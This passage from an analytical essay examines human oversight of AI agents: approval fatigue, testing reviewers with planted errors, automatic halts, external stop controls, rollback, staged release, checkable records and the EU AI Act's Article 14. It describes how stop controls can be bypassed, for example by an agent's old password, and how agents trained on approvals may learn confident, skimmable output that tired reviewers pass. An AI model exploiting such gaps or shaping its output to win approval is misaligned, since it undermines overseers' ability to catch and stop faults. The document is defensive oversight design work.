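Approval also becomes less useful as reviewers tire and lose skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. It points to the loss of skill that Bainbridge described and to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even experienced developers rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow the plan it showed them or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

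Training could make this worse. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agents will learn to write that way, and users will then examine the work even less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents outpace their reviewers and the reviewers approve work by reflex. This can last a long time before any visible failure.

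Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment of their own and rely on other people's research. The evidence that automation erodes skill is fairly strong, but the training loop is still mostly a prediction. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but this is weak evidence about engineers reviewing code. One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a page to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise one step of a plan already under way. That difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

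Employers can test a reviewer by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. In the two-period example, the reviewer had to catch at least 63% of faults, so if a reviewer finds only 18 of 40 planted errors (45%), the review probably costs more than it saves. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and somebody has to remove any that the reviewer misses. Employers can also check whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

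Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing better. They also suggest breaks, shifts, and having reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. They advise against choosing reviewers who benefit when the agent's work is approved. All of this takes more staff time, which reduces the savings from using agents.

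### Automatic halts and the default to stop

An automatic halt can bring in a person when an agent stops making progress. The design for server agents halts an agent that repeatedly fails to repair the same thing, repeatedly requests forbidden actions, or makes a change that does not improve the problem it was meant to fix. The designers consider runaway loops the most likely harm because they can happen without an attacker. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps (2026)* recommends budgets for time, tool use and risk, which set a definite point where the agent must stop, ask for help or undo its work.

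Halts leave tasks unfinished, as *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity (2026)* points out, and limits that adjust to demand can lower the quality of the output unless engineers tune them carefully. If a halt interrupts an agent that is moving customer records between databases, some records may end up in both databases and others in neither. Designers therefore have to choose safe places to stop. They also have to avoid thresholds that encourage a rush to act before the halt, as those for China's trading halts did.

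Restarting a system needs as much care as halting it. Staff under pressure to get the system running may restart it without looking for the cause of the halt. A company could require them to record what they found, and let the system resume at a tenth of its normal speed until they are sure the problem is fixed.

A system can be designed to stop by default if nobody responds. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents (2026)*, an agent can postpone an action while it waits for a decision. If none comes in time, the software can return the agent to its last saved state and reverse or compensate for what it has done since. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, uncertainty is also a reason to pause.

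Stopping by default can interrupt harmless work and endanger people who depend on the system. A heart monitor should not switch off just because a nurse has not confirmed that it may continue. A better default is a simpler mode that keeps measuring the patient's pulse and sounds an alarm.

### A separate stop command

A stop button inside an agent's own program may fail if the program freezes or the agent changes the code. A safer design controls something the agent needs but cannot alter. OpenAI's 35-second stop does this by cutting off model output at the servers. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, agents can reach only the AI model and a gateway that carries out their actions, so operators can stop all of an agent's actions by closing the gateway.

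This arrangement delays every action, and a fault in the gateway stops all the agents at once. Engineers also have to find and close every route that bypasses the gateway. If one agent has an old password that works without the gateway, it can keep using that password after the stop command.

Operators may not be able to tell from the control panel whether a control works. *Bounded Loops* reports a defect in its own software for limiting agents that operators could not have detected from outside, because everything they could inspect was correct. A stop command therefore needs regular drills on harmless jobs.

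### Reversible first moves and staged release

*Task-State Governance (2026)* puts some actions between reversible and irreversible because software can only compensate for them, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken message. The proposed design marks the steps that the software cannot undo, so that an undo button does not give users a false sense of safety.

Designers can make more actions reversible by saving a copy of whatever an agent is about to change. *Parallax (2026)* does this before every destructive action, but a saved copy can't retrieve an email or reverse a change in another company's system. The design therefore calls for human approval of irreversible actions outside its control. *When Agents Act Unwatched (2026)* extends this into a general rule that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.

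Saved copies take up storage and become less useful as other people change the same data. In experiments with files, databases and browsers, Waghmare and Sufi found that recovery depended on what the software had saved, what had changed since then, and how people restored the data. *Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works, about 6%, included a way to roll back.

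Staged release applies the same principle to a whole system by exposing a few users or machines first. In the two-period example, suppose the company begins with the reviewable system and switches to full speed only if it learns that there is no fault. It earns 90 in the first period and, nine times out of ten, 100 in the second:

90 + 0.9 × 100 = 180

This is better than using either system throughout, because the company gives up speed only while it is learning.

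The first stage of a rollout has to include enough machines to reveal a fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one machine in 100, a company needs to try the update on about 300 machines, and for one that affects one in 10,000, about 30,000. These machines must resemble the ones updated later, and the trial must last long enough for the fault to appear. An hour would have been enough to catch CrowdStrike's faulty update, but not an error that appears only when a company closes its monthly accounts. During the trial, everyone outside the first stage goes without the improvement.

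### Output and records that people can check

A reviewer needs to know how an agent reached its result, as well as the result itself. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing agents on ordinary scientific tasks, and examined three ways of overseeing agents: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering it by setting instructions and limits in advance.

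In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they audited the agent's steps.

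But auditing every step takes a long time. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which five agents worked together to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. An agent's own explanation is shorter but may be incomplete or wrong, so it is a poor substitute for the record.

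Live monitoring can be much quicker if it shows the right information. For another task, the lead researcher used a graph of the movement of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should move in opposite directions, and a person can see at a glance if they don't. But some errors would not be visible on the graph. For example, one programming language numbers video frames from zero and another starts at one, and an agent that overlooked this could attach every label to the wrong frame while the graph still looked plausible.

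Steering can prevent some mistakes before the work starts. The researchers disagreed about how much of the scientific method to include in an agent's instructions. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with brief ones, but it used more tokens and so cost more. Detailed instructions also take an expert's time to write, and in a test they can give away so much of the method that the agent's success is weak evidence of its ability.

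These findings come from one laboratory that was testing agents, so everyday users may have different problems. Passi also worked on the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so the two studies are not independent. Still, the fruit fly example is good evidence that a correct answer can hide a bad method. Passi and Singh also observed that builders put more effort into helping people intervene than into helping them understand what an agent has done, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of the work.

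Where possible, designers can avoid the problem by asking for output that a program can check completely, as with machine-checked proofs.

### Practising the manual mode

When people stop an automated system, somebody may have to do its work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the task without AI, so that they keep their skills and can still judge the agents' output.

Suppose agents let an employee do three times as much work as they could alone. Ten days with agents then produce as much as 30 days of unaided work. If the employee works without agents on one of those days, the total falls to 28, a loss of about 7%. Even if agents let the employee do a thousand times as much work, one unaided day in ten would reduce output by less than 10%.

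A manual mode usually cannot handle the normal volume, though. If an insurance company's automated agents settle 10,000 claims a day and its staff can settle 500, the company has to decide beforehand which claims staff will handle first. Staff should practice with difficult cases, sometimes without warning, because people who have only rehearsed a script may fail when events depart from it, as the Patriot crews' experience showed.

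### What to build in from the start

Companies can usually change numbers and procedures later, but adding missing records or a point of control is much harder once other systems depend on the fast version.

| Design choice | Build in from the start | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on rate and quantity | A checkpoint that every action must pass | The exact limits |
| Approval in advance | A way to hold and preview an action | The list of actions that need approval |
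| Automatic halts and default to stop | Safe places to stop | Thresholds and waiting times |
| Separate stop command | A control the agent cannot alter or avoid | Who may use it |
| Reversible moves and staged release | Saved copies, and a way to update a few machines at a time | The size and length of each stage |
| Checkable output | Records that link each result to the steps behind it | Graphs, alerts and summaries |
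| Manual mode | Tools for doing the work by hand | The practice timetable |

Records are the clearest case for building oversight in from the start. *Always-On Agents* explains that nobody can trace and undo an action's effects if the software did not record the necessary information when the agent acted. Engineers can add a review checkpoint to an existing system, but they then have to find every route around it and persuade users to accept the delay. Plans for keeping staff skills also belong near the start. Regular practice can wait a few months, but it has to begin before everyone who knew how to do the work has left.

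Before a system runs, its designers can only guess how often it will set off an alarm. It is often better to set the exact thresholds after running the system at low speed for a few weeks and counting the alarms.

### Common rules and Article 14

These measures, like batch auctions at stock exchanges, would be easier to adopt if a rule required them of every competitor. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents (2025)* proposes legal limits on how much agency developers may give AI systems, and compares these limits to emission standards. But regulators would first need a way to measure agency as dependably as inspectors measure emissions.

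Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which fall into two main groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to safety laws, such as medical devices.

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults and interpret its output. They must also be able to reject or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The developer must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Developers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both.

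The rules are stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

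Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a regulator could argue that a fast system takes too long to stop. But the article does not require a person to approve each action, and it sets no maximum stopping time for companies to design to. Chiodo and colleagues also criticise the law for not distinguishing between a person who can only halt a system and one whose answers shape its decisions.

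These requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union signed an amendment that set the start at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system on the market before then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore release a fast system just before the deadline and avoid Article 14 for as long as it made no major changes, which gives companies an incentive to leave human oversight out of the original design.

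One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Even after Article 14 takes effect, it will leave large gaps. The Act exempts military systems, such as a Patriot battery, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market, such as an AI company's internal training runs.

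### Whether a nominal reviewer is worse than none

Some critics argue that a reviewer who has no real chance of catching mistakes does more harm than good. Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents can become "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they could not have prevented. Chiodo and colleagues add that this can protect a faulty system, because the organisation blames the person and keeps using the system. Managers may also take more risks because they believe someone is checking.

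The critics are right about a reviewer who cannot notice or stop anything. In the two-period example, such a reviewer costs 19 and prevents no losses. Removing the reviewer saves that money but does not reduce the danger. The company should either give the reviewer fewer cases, more time and the authority to stop the system, or rely openly on other controls and hold the managers who approved them responsible.

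A weak reviewer can still be useful if managers do not count on them too much. Someone who catches a third of faults reduces the harm by a third, which may be worthwhile if the review is cheap. But if managers run twice as much risky work because somebody is watching, the harm rises by a third instead:

2 × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 1.33

Managers can set a system's limits as if nobody will review its work, and loosen them only after tests with planted errors show how much the reviewer catches.
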